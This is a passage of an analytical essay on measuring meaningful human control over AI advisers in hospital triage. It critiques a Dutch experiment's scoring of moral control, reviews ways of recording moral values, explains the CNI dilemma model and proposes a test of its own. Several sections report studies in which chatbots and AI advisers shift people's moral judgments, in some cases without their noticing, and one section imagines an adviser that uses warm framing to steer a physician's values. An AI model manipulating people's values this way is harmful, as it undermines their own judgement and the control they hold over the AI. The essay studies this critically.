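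The paper lists other limitations. There were few participants and none had medical training, so they may have struggled with triage itself as well as with controlling an unfamiliar agent. Only one expert judged compliance. The questionnaires asked participants to remember how a decision had felt, which is harder than reporting a feeling as it happens.

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that their measure of moral control was not sensitive enough, yet their abstract recommends the three components together as a practical way to assess meaningful human control. Their results give some support to measuring compliance, but none to the claim that they can measure moral control.

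### What the agent's formula could do

The pre-instructed agent can be used to check the measure itself, because the researchers had given it the participant's values. Their published formulas are detailed enough to work out how the measure would score an agent that applied those values without mistakes. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not make this calculation, so the reasoning that follows is not theirs.

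The agent began with 1 point for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, as in the 2021 study. It then added a priority score:

priority = (fitness + age + profession + gender + marital status) / 5

Each factor ranged from −1 to +1, so the priority score did too. A total of at least 3 meant intensive care, a total from 2 up to 3 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. If no bed of the right kind was free, the patient went one level down.

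For example, a patient may have mild symptoms and average fitness, and the participant may favour them as strongly as possible on all four social factors. The patient's priority score is then 4/5, or 0.8, and the total is 1.8. The agent sends the patient home. The scoring rule gives −1 for sending a favoured patient home, even though the agent has applied the participant's values in full.

The next table shows the result for each level of symptoms when fitness is average and beds are free. The results are based on the assumption that the rule worked in reverse for patients whom the participant ranked lower, so home scored +1 and intensive care −1. This assumption fits the researchers' explanation of the measure.

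| Symptoms | All four social factors in the patient's favour | All four against the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Total 1.8, home, scores −1 | Total 0.2, home, scores +1 |
| Moderate | Total 2.8, ward, scores 0 | Total 1.2, home, scores +1 |
| Severe | Total 3.8, intensive care, scores +1 | Total 2.2, ward, scores 0 |

An agent that follows the participant's values perfectly gets +1 for only three of these six patients. The worst row is the one for mild symptoms, where both patients go home because they are not very ill, whatever the participant's values. The measure still counts one decision as a success for those values and the other as a failure. To be sent to the ward, a patient with mild symptoms would need the maximum on all five factors, including very high fitness. If the participant favours parents and care workers, that patient would have to be someone like a very fit 85-year-old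 who still works as a nurse and has children living at home.

A shortage of beds lowers the scores further. Once the ward is full, the favoured patient with moderate symptoms also goes home, and the score falls from 0 to −1. With nine beds for 16 patients, this must have happened fairly often.

The measure could also miss decisions that the participant's values did change. Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate their formula with a participant who favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. One patient is a single male librarian, aged 28, with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His priority score is −0.8 and his total is 1.2, so he goes home. If the participant had expressed no preferences, the agent would have used the guideline's values for age and profession and ignored his gender and marital status. His youth would then have cancelled out his low fitness, and his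 total would have been exactly 2, enough for a ward bed.

The other patient in their illustration is a married nurse, aged 62, with the same symptoms and fitness. Her total is 2.6, so she goes to the ward. Without the participant's preferences, and if she had not caught the virus at work, her total would have been 1.8 and she would have gone home. The participant's values therefore led to her getting the bed, but the scoring rule treats a ward bed as unrelated to personal values, so this decision scores 0.

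For an agent like this one, the measured values could determine who got a bed, but the scoring rule was badly suited to showing it. It is therefore wrong to conclude that the values did not influence the decisions.

The published averages fit this explanation, perhaps too well. The pre-instructed agent's average of −0.14 is small, but with a standard deviation of 0.11 and 21 participants, it is nearly six standard errors below zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the four rounds together, which hides this result. Taken at face value, the numbers mean that an agent carrying people's values reliably scored as acting slightly against them, which is a clear failure for a measure of moral control.

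The standard deviation for the advice round, also in the table, is 0.98, which is a reason for some caution. If every participant's average had to lie between −1 and +1, a spread that wide would require nearly all the averages to be close to −1 or +1, which is very unlikely over 16 patients. The score may have added up several factors and could therefore go beyond 1, or the table may contain an error. The published rule also doesn't cover how to score a patient whom the participant favours for her age but not for her marital status. Someone would need the original data to settle these points.

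The researchers could have seen the effect of the values by running the same 16 patients through the formula twice, with and without the participant's answers. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a way of steering language models through their instructions, includes a demonstration of this kind of comparison. A thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model treats the thief first because of the injuries when its instructions specify no particular value. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites their greater "moral merit". One demonstration is weak evidence about language models in general, but the changed choice shows the value's influence in this case.

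The weights given to the factors also matter. In the 2021 study, two favourable factors were enough to move a patient with mild symptoms from home to the ward, while in the later experiment all four were not enough for someone of average fitness. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that control exercised in advance contributes little to meaningful human control. They may be right, but their test used only eight short answers, the formula usually gave symptoms more weight than those answers, and participants could not correct the agent afterwards. In the original design described by van der Waa and colleagues, people revised the agent's values after every task.

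### Values that the guideline shared or forbade

Even high scores would have been hard to interpret, because two of the four factors in the value questions, age and profession, were also in the guideline. Two participants who followed the guideline exactly would both give younger patients priority and make identical decisions, without using their own values. But if one had said that the young should come first and the other that the old should, the first would tend to score above zero for moral control and the second below it.

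The agent also treated some different values as the same. If a participant said that age should not count, the agent applied the guideline, which favours the young. It then counted age on every card and gave each age group exactly the same points as it did for a participant who had said that the young should have priority. In the 2021 study, the same answer had left age out of the score. The change may have made the agent more compliant, but it also made the agent apply a rule that the participant had rejected.

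This matters because "age should not count" is a common and serious moral position, which the official guideline addresses at some length. Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG, which represent Dutch medical specialists and doctors, defend priority for younger generations with the "fair innings" argument that everyone should have as equal a chance as possible to live through the different stages of life. To the charge of age discrimination, they reply that people pass through different ages but not through different sexes or ethnic groups. A participant could well have considered these arguments and disagreed.

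The official guideline also gives some care workers priority, but on narrower grounds than the simplified version. They must have had frequent, risky contact with different patients, in a part of the health service that was short of protective equipment. The priority compensates them for a risk from which society failed to protect them, so a nurse who caught the virus on her last shift before retiring could still qualify. The guideline rejects the popular argument that hospitals need their staff back quickly, because recovery from intensive care takes a long time. The agent in the experiment gave points for profession and infection at work without using the guideline's reasons, and a participant who favoured care workers for some other reason would have looked the same as one who shared them.

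The official guideline allows age and profession to be considered only when choosing between patients who need intensive care at practically the same time and have similar chances of survival. Hospitals may not use these criteria to allocate ward beds. The agent added them to every patient's score, including the scores of patients with mild symptoms who did not need intensive care. Some of its decisions therefore had little to do with the dilemma the guideline was written for.

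Gender and marital status raise the opposite problem. The official guideline forbids hospitals to consider a patient's sex or personal relationships, so participants' values could have differed from the rule, as a test of moral control requires. But to differ from it, a participant would have had to favour, for example, men over women or parents over people without children. A high score would then have meant that the team discriminated as instructed, which many people would regard as a reason to give the participant less control.

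The national plan left little room for physicians' personal values. It was binding on all hospitals, allowed no local changes, and gave the decision to a multidisciplinary triage team. If code black had occurred, that team would have had to ignore half of the factors the researchers asked participants about.

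## How can a person's moral values be established well enough to serve as a standard?

Even with a better scoring rule, a test like the triage experiment needs an accurate record of what the person values. Researchers can build that record by asking people directly, having them choose between many pairs of patients, talking through their reasons with them, or asking them afterwards whether they stand by their decisions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation, in which people decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

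### Asking people what matters

Asking people directly about their values is quick, but they often don't know in advance what will matter to them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. They asked which facts about a patient should count in deciding who gets a transplant, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for a decision and the reasons for it. One participant first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but got stuck on that fact when faced with a specific pair, because it now seemed to indicate the patient's quality of life. A questionnaire with only the opening question would have recorded that working hours didn't matter to this participant.

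Many participants said they decided by weighting each fact, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. A physician could confuse the two as well, since a person can consistently think that age has no place in an official rule and still care about it at the bedside.

People may also name more considerations than they use. In a larger survey, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) compared how important participants rated each fact with how important it was in their choices. The gap was widest among participants whose answers were steadiest. They seem to have relied on a few facts while reporting that several mattered. They weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because a fact can matter to someone and still rarely change their decision.

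### Working back from choices

The second method leaves the weights to a calculation. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person adds up weighted differences between the two patients:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the person chooses patient A and patient B, respectively. A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for one fact, such as the years of life each would gain, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that fact. The logarithm turns the odds into a score that is zero when the person is equally likely to choose either patient.

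Suppose a physician sees two kinds of pair ten times each, mixed in with others. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

| How patient A differs from patient B | Times she chooses A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Would gain 10 more years of life | 8 of 10 | ln(8/2) = 1.39 |
| Has one more child | 7 of 10 | ln(7/3) = 0.85 |

Her weight for a year of life is 1.39/10, or about 0.14, and her weight for a child is 0.85, so one child counts about as much to her as six years of life. The model also predicts choices she hasn't made yet. If A would gain ten more years than B, but B has two children and A has none, the score is 1.39 − 2 × 0.85 = −0.31, which gives her a 42 per cent chance of choosing A.

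Twenty choices are far too few to estimate her weights confidently, because the standard error of the weight for a child is about 0.69, almost as large as the weight itself. The absolute size of the weights also depends on how consistently she chooses, so the ratio between them shows her priorities.

More choices would not help if the physician doesn't add things up in this way. Half of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple sum. One of them saw little difference between one child and two losing a parent, because the suffering is enormous either way. If the physician thinks like this, B's second child adds nothing, and her chance of choosing A rises from 42 to 63 per cent. Two other participants thought dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

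A model can predict every choice a person makes without identifying the value behind those choices. Some participants favoured patients who had waited longer because they took a long wait as a sign of urgency, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. The model could give waiting time the same weight for both groups, yet they would disagree about a patient who had waited nine years and was in no immediate danger. An AI agent given only the weight could not determine which group's view it was applying.

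### Would they choose the same way again?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked the same people about the same pairs of patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the list of facts rearranged to make participants less likely to recognise them.

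In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants chose the patient they usually chose at least 99 per cent of the time. Participants disagreed with one another on the other three. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependant but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. On these three pairs, participants made their usual choice 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent for someone who tossed a coin for a pair 20 times. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

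Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and when a window asked them to confirm a decision on one of the repeated pairs, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Their choices varied most when the two patients' weighted totals were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the same answers, which could exaggerate this link, but the link also appeared in the larger survey, where the weights were estimated from other pairs.

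This wavering limits how high a team can score on a measure of moral control. Someone who picks their usual patient 86 per cent of the time will give different answers to the same case on two separate days about 24 per cent of the time. If a researcher recorded one answer per case, a team that always acted on the person's usual preference would match the record in only 86 per cent of such cases.

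Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, only slightly more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73 per cent. The researchers also fitted models to choices generated by a fixed rule with no exceptions, and those models agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. About half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from fitting each model to only 60 choices.

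The larger survey covered 404 people over three to five sessions and gave eight facts about each patient. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, two-thirds dropped out before a third valid session, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. The steadier participants tended to rely increasingly on the fact they cared about most. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone. For the least steady participants, models trained on an early session mostly got worse at predicting later ones, so a record of someone's values can go out of date within days.

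All these participants were lay people with nothing at stake. Physicians who make such decisions for a living may well be more consistent, but showing this would require asking them the same questions more than once.

The results also make it harder to choose test cases, because the pairs with the steadiest answers were those on which nearly everyone agreed. Such pairs reveal almost nothing about how one person's values differ from another's. The most useful cases would be those that divide people but that the physician being tested answers the same way every time. To find them, a researcher has to question each physician repeatedly before the team starts work.

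### Talking it through, and looking back

A conversation can show what a fact stands for, as with waiting time, and where a person is still undecided. In the interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed a stated opinion while explaining it, and 6 said they were unsure of their judgments or might decide differently with more information. A survey would have recorded their choices but not their doubt. However, interviews are slow, and each took about 45 minutes to cover three pairs of patients.

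It is also hard to tell whether someone who changes their mind in an interview has discovered a value or just formed one. Keswani and colleagues think people partly construct their preferences as they deliberate, and see this as a reason to include discussion, since the resulting preferences may represent the person better. That seems right if the interviewer is neutral. But if the interviewer keeps asking about children, the finished record may give children more weight than the person otherwise would have.

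People can also invent the reasons they give. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. Four times, each participant then saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and was asked to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it confused Lucifer with a planet. These were quick judgments about unfamiliar text, and people hold moral views more firmly. Still, Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed only a third to a half of the reversals as they happened, and some defended the opposite of what they had said.

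This is a serious problem for the fourth method, asking people afterwards whether they stand by the team's decisions. A physician who reviews a list of decisions at the end of a shift may find good reasons for nearly all of them, whoever made them. A researcher could check for this by including a few swapped decisions, in which the bed goes to the patient the team had turned down. If the physician approves of those just as often, the approval is very weak evidence. The researcher would have to reveal the swaps promptly, because people who accept a swapped choice sometimes come to prefer it.

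Unlike the other methods, looking back can reveal values nobody thought to ask about. By looking back, the supervisor of the AI secretary found out that her instructions had left out her students.

### Sixty-two cadets and two pieces of advice

So far the difficulty has been to record values that exist apart from the AI, but working with an adviser for months may also change what a person values. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 62 US military cadets, who spent three months of a course working with an adviser on simulated command tasks such as checking targets. The study randomly assigned 21 of them to a human adviser and the other 41 to a humanoid robot.

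At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

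They answered once without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favours option 5, and they answered again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they gave a third answer.

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the advice came from the human or the robot. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 (93 per cent) changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

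Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 cadets as having adopted a lasting change, but the paper's counts suggest that 13 of them moved with whichever advice came last. Altogether, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less so. Six of the 19 had ignored the first advice and moved only after the second. The remaining 13, all from the group of 14, had become less protective after the first advice, then moved back past their starting point after the second.

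The answers of the 16 who returned are also ambiguous. About a fifth of all the cadets had started at option 1. A cadet who started there, moved away and then came back may have been standing by a considered view or following advice for the second time, and the answers would be the same in either case.

Ordinary wavering can't explain the pattern, because it would go in both directions, and every cadet who changed after the second advice moved towards fewer civilian deaths. But the design leaves several other explanations open. No group answered three times without advice, so nobody knows how many cadets would have changed their answers just because they were asked repeatedly. Everyone received the two recommendations in the same order. The first answer came after three months with the adviser, so any influence during those months was already part of the baseline.

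The cadets may also have changed their answers to please the researchers. Someone asked the same question three times, each time after new advice, can guess that the study is about changing minds. One cadet wrote of the adviser, which the study called SIEMA, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death". Such statements of plain deference were rare, never exceeding 8 per cent of the explanations.

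Most explanations gave moral reasons, which tended to match the latest advice. Among the cadets with the robot, the share who mentioned keeping total deaths down fell from 49 per cent after the first recommendation to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. The advice may have drawn their attention to something they cared about, or they may have chosen a reason to fit an answer they had already given. A few kept to a limit of their own. One accepted the aim of fewer deaths but took the next best option, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

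### Persuaded, or just moved?

If advice works by giving people reasons, advice without reasons should work less well. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this by asking 1,269 people whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser.

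| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers could detect no effect from the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any way out. The result is strong evidence that a shift towards an adviser's view doesn't by itself show a response to reasons. Some people may still have reasoned, since the considerations on each side are familiar and a bare recommendation might have been enough to bring them to mind.

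Other experiments suggest that some changes are more than agreement with the last thing a person read. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then a week later discussed them with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks after the conversations, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and about 1.0 in how strongly they leaned towards good outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7.

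Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments and weren't merely complying. But participants may also have remembered their earlier answers, because the dilemmas were the same. A second experiment, with 274 people, makes it less likely that memory explains the whole result. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more strongly towards rules than a group with no chatbot, and this leaning was associated with less support for new policies the chatbot had never discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such wider effect. Participants judged the policies after the conversations and weren't followed up later, so this experiment can't show how long the wider effect lasted.

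In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, for example a manager promoting a relative who works badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were at 6.8 two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

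The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison condition doesn't rule out this explanation, because its steady average of around 5.4 combines high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Their evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing, but they could still have noticed that the persuasive one was arguing with them.

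Even a change in values that lasts for years could be either good or bad for moral control. Suppose a physician ranks patients by the years of life they stand to gain. An adviser points out that people with lifelong disabilities will then nearly always lose, and after some thought the physician gives years of life less weight. This is good deliberation, but a researcher who used the physician's earlier answers as the standard would count it as a loss of control. Now suppose the adviser never mentions disability but uses the warmest terms for the patients who would free a bed soonest, until the physician sincerely comes to favour them. This new value may last just as long. The physician's judgement shapes the team's decisions in both cases, but in the second the adviser has shaped that judgement in a way the physician would probably object to on learning of it.

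### What to record, and when

Telling these possibilities apart requires records from several points in time. The earliest should be made before the physician first works with the adviser, and should include the physician's judgments of the same cases on at least two days, so that later changes can be compared with normal variation. The cadet study had no such record.

While the team is working, it is useful to record the physician's opinion before seeing the advice, the advice itself with any reasons, and the physician's reply. If bare recommendations move the physician as much as reasoned ones do, the reasons probably aren't what persuades them. It also helps to vary the order of the advisers, because a physician who ends up agreeing with whichever one spoke last has not been weighing the arguments. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values side by side, which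 would also avoid presenting one of them last.

Some weeks later, the physician should judge new cases without the adviser, and a comparison group that never had one should do the same. New cases are better than old ones because nobody can answer them from memory.

The remaining record comes from asking the physician to reflect. The researcher could lay out the physician's earlier and later answers with the best arguments for each, explain how the hospital had set up the adviser, and ask which answers the physician now endorses. A physician who drops the new value on learning that the adviser was built for quick turnover had probably lost some control, but there is good reason to think the physician changed their own mind if they keep the value and can explain it in a case the adviser never raised. This conversation also influences the physician, and whoever chooses the arguments can affect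 the result.

With these records, a researcher can score the team against the physician's values from before and after working with the adviser, and should report both scores. An adviser that talked every physician on a ward into the same view would score almost perfectly against their later values. The earlier records would show that the physicians used to disagree, although a very good argument could also have brought them to agree.

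## Which tests could separate moral judgement from obedience to a rule?

Once researchers have a record of what a physician values, they can look for cases where the guideline favours one patient and she favours the other. For decades, psychologists have studied a similar conflict between the norm against killing and the number of lives someone could save by breaking it. Some of their methods apply here too, although they were not studying teams or hospital guidelines.

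### Consequences, norms and inaction

Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five others may care a great deal about saving lives or very little about killing. Someone who refuses may object to killing or just prefer to do nothing. A person's choice in a single dilemma doesn't show which of these motives is behind it. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues therefore introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). It uses people's choices to estimate their sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

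Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one example from *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a hospital director in a developing country must decide what to do about a foreign student who has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give the student a drug that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two, the director can save her by taking her out of quarantine and sending her home for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus.

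| Version | Proposed action | What the virus does to others | Moral norm | Consequences | People who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give her the drug | Kills children and old people | Against | In favour | 48% |
| 2 | Give her the drug | Causes stomach cramps | Against | Against | 36% |
| 3 | Send her home | Causes stomach cramps | In favour | In favour | 70% |
| 4 | Send her home | Kills children and old people | In favour | Against | 58% |

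The percentages are what the model predicts for an average dilemma of each type, given estimates from a Chinese study, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*. For all its participants together, C was 0.120, N was 0.249 and I was 0.451. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, set out the equations, in which p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of acting in the four versions:

p₁ = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

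p₂ = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₃ = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₄ = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

A person's answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I. In version 2, the norm and the consequences both count against acting, so people act only when their answer follows neither and they don't prefer inaction. The probability of this is 0.880 × 0.751 × 0.549, or about 0.36. If the virus is deadly, the consequences favour acting, which adds C and raises the probability of acting to 0.48.

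According to Gawronski and Ng, the model shows that people with many psychopathic traits are less sensitive than others to both consequences and norms, and less inclined towards inaction. This explains why they are readier to push the stranger off the bridge, a choice that could otherwise suggest they care more about the greater good. N also predicts some real behaviour. When people guessed 70 coin flips and reported their own success, those with a higher N were less likely to cheat, whether the money went to them or to charity. Over a month, scores for C and N were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but the correlation for I was only 0.41.

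### What the scores leave open

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a preference for inaction can itself come from a moral norm, "first, do no harm". They also doubt that the norms in different versions of a dilemma are equally strong. In one version, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and in another, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing is probably much stronger than the norm that one should stop a colleague from killing, and the colleague may know something the surgeon doesn't. Overriding an AI adviser raises the same difficulty, since a physician may hold back because she suspects that the adviser has detected something she missed.

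Baron and Goodwin also asked participants which norms applied and which consequences were worse, and many disagreed with the researchers' classification. Gawronski and Ng reply that N captures only rule-conforming judgements, which agree with a norm for whatever reason. They never meant it to capture rule-following judgements, which come from consciously considering the norm. This defends the model well, but it means N can't separate moral judgement from obedience. A physician who thinks about each patient, one who obeys a rule and one who acts from habit could all have the same score.

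The order of the parameters is also a problem. Liu and Liao argue that people who considered norms only after consequences would never feel torn between them. For the four probabilities in the example, putting N before C in the equations changes C from 0.12 to 0.15 and N from 0.25 to 0.22. Both versions fit the data equally well. Gawronski and Ng report that the original findings held up when the order changed, so the order affects the size of a score more than comparisons between groups.

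Liu and Liao propose simple differences instead:

C = (p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄) / 2

N = (p₃ − p₁ + p₄ − p₂) / 2

Feng and Liu (2022) point out in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* that these scores can be negative, whereas the CNI model's can't go below zero. This matters for guidelines because a physician who thinks a guideline's age preference should be reversed will regularly choose against it, and a score of zero would hide this.

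The CNI model also needs some people to act against both the norm and the consequences, for example by giving the drug in version 2. Baron and Goodwin (2021) suspect that people do this because the dilemmas are ambiguous. Gawronski and Ng accept that the model can't produce a full set of estimates for someone who always follows the norm, so it would fail for a perfectly obedient team. Testing one physician would also require an individual score, which the original method could not reliably provide from 24 dilemmas. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* uses a newer version that can.

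Finally, the dilemmas all concern harm and care, while a triage guideline is largely about fairness. Gawronski and Ng think the method is harder to extend to fairness because people agree less about fairness norms. For a hospital, the model's most useful feature is that it varies the norm and the consequences separately, so the effect of each can be measured.

### When people allow an exception

People also break rules for reasons that have little to do with the number of lives at stake. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against jumping a queue. They used 25 short stories set in a deli, at an airport or outside a bathroom, and asked 301 online participants whether the person in the story could go to the front. One customer had dropped his spoon and needed another, one wanted to buy a second soda, and one was diabetic and urgently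 needed sugar.

Approval of cutting in varied by degree from story to story. If everyone had followed the rule "Don't cut in", they would have rejected every request. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule that lets people cut in if they don't want the main service (at the deli, buying food), but it didn't explain the variation either. They conclude that people's reasoning is more sophisticated than a simple rule. However, a request could get 60 per cent approval even if each person applied a simple rule, as long as their rules differed. To exclude this possibility, researchers would have to look at each person's answers across many stories.

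Participants also rated how the line-jumping would affect the people in the queue, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation cut in. Of all the ratings, this last one was most closely related to whether they approved. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people ask themselves what would happen if everyone did the same. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already disapproves may expect worse results.

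The question is still useful in a hospital. When a physician departs from the guideline, a researcher can ask whether every physician should do the same for every patient in that situation. A physician who has noticed something the guideline leaves out should be able to say yes and describe the situation, but one who did a favour for a friend's mother will find this harder.

### Applying these ideas to AI

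Looking inside an AI adviser may not show whether it is making moral judgements or applying some other standard. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 language models for components specific to morality. Removing the attention heads it found, which pass information between words, reduced the models' preference between paired examples by a fifth to a quarter. But the reduction was at least as large for other norms as for moral ones.

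The models could classify a matter as moral. When they completed the phrase "is a matter of", their answers matched human annotators' judgements of the relevant standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Yet removing or exchanging this information weakened the moral preference by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. So a model can classify a question as moral and still answer it largely with the components it uses for other norms. This does not prove that the models lack moral judgement, because the same may be true of people. But researchers will probably learn more about what an adviser responds to by changing the cases.

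The CNI design also helps to interpret experiments on people who receive advice. On the scale that Tossell and colleagues gave their military cadets, the option with the fewest total deaths also killed every civilian. A cadet who moved towards it after the first advice may have come to care more about the total, or less about protecting civilians. The dilemma of the stranger on the bridge has the same ambiguity. Extra versions of the war in which sparing the civilians also led to the fewest deaths would have helped to separate the two explanations. The scale did have the advantage of allowing compromises, which 61 per cent of the cadets chose at first.

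### A proposed test for a team

The test proposed here combines these ideas. None of the researchers named above has run it, and all its data are invented.

A physician and an AI adviser see 60 simulated pairs of patients. Each pair has its own free bed, so no decision uses up a bed that a later patient needs. In 20 pairs, the guideline agrees with the physician's recorded values. In another 20, it does not cover the choice, and in the remaining 20 it conflicts with her values. The researcher tells her that the guideline is hospital policy but that she may depart from it when she thinks a case requires it. Participants in the Dutch triage experiment did not have that option.

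The researcher also controls the advice. In each group of 20, the adviser recommends the patient whom the physician's values favour ten times and the other patient ten times. A regression then estimates how much each influence contributes to the decisions:

D = b₀ + b₁R + b₂V + b₃M

D is 1 if the first patient in the pair gets the bed and −1 if the second one does. R, V and M are coded the same way for the patient favoured by the rule, the physician's values and the machine, except that R is 0 when the guideline does not cover the case. Each of the three influences favours the first patient as often as the second. A weight of 0 means an influence made no difference, and a weight of 1 means the team always followed it.

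| Team | Matched her values when the guideline agreed (of 20) | When it was silent (of 20) | When it conflicted (of 20) | Matched the advice (of 60) | Weight of rule | Weight of values | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the guideline | 19 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the AI's advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Acts on its leader's judgement | 19 | 18 | 17 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

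Because the cases are balanced, the weights are easy to check by hand. The team that acts on its leader's judgement matched her values 54 times and went against them six times, which gives a weight of (54 − 6)/60, or 0.80. The guideline gave an answer in 40 pairs, and the team followed it in 22 and departed from it in 18, which gives (22 − 18)/40, or 0.10. With so few cases, the standard error of this second weight is about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. The weights are Liu and Liao's differences in another form, so they can also be negative.

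Leaving the advice out of the regression would be a serious mistake. If the adviser happened to recommend the physician's preferred patient in 19, 18 and 17 pairs of the three sets of 20, a team that always copied it would get 0.10 for the rule and 0.80 for her values, the same scores as the team that acts on its leader's judgement. Controlling the advice removes this problem, but it also means that in half of the pairs where the guideline and the physician agree, the adviser recommends the other patient, and she may soon stop listening to it. A more sensible adviser would be more realistic, but the researcher would need more pairs to separate its influence from the physician's.

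The weights show which factors the decisions correlate with, but not whether anyone understands the reasons. The researcher therefore repeats some pairs and changes one thing at a time. For example, a man of 70 might arrive before an equally fit woman of 45. The guideline favours the younger patient, and so does the adviser in every version. The physician thinks the bed should go to whoever arrived first, because that is fair.

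| What the researcher changes | Team that obeys | Team that copies | Team that acts on its leader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The woman | The woman | The man |
| The guideline now favours whoever arrived first | The man | The woman | The man |
| The woman would have arrived first, but her ambulance went to the wrong address | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| The two patients swap places on the screen | The woman | The woman | The man |
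| A colleague who puts remaining years of life first takes over | The woman | The woman | The woman |

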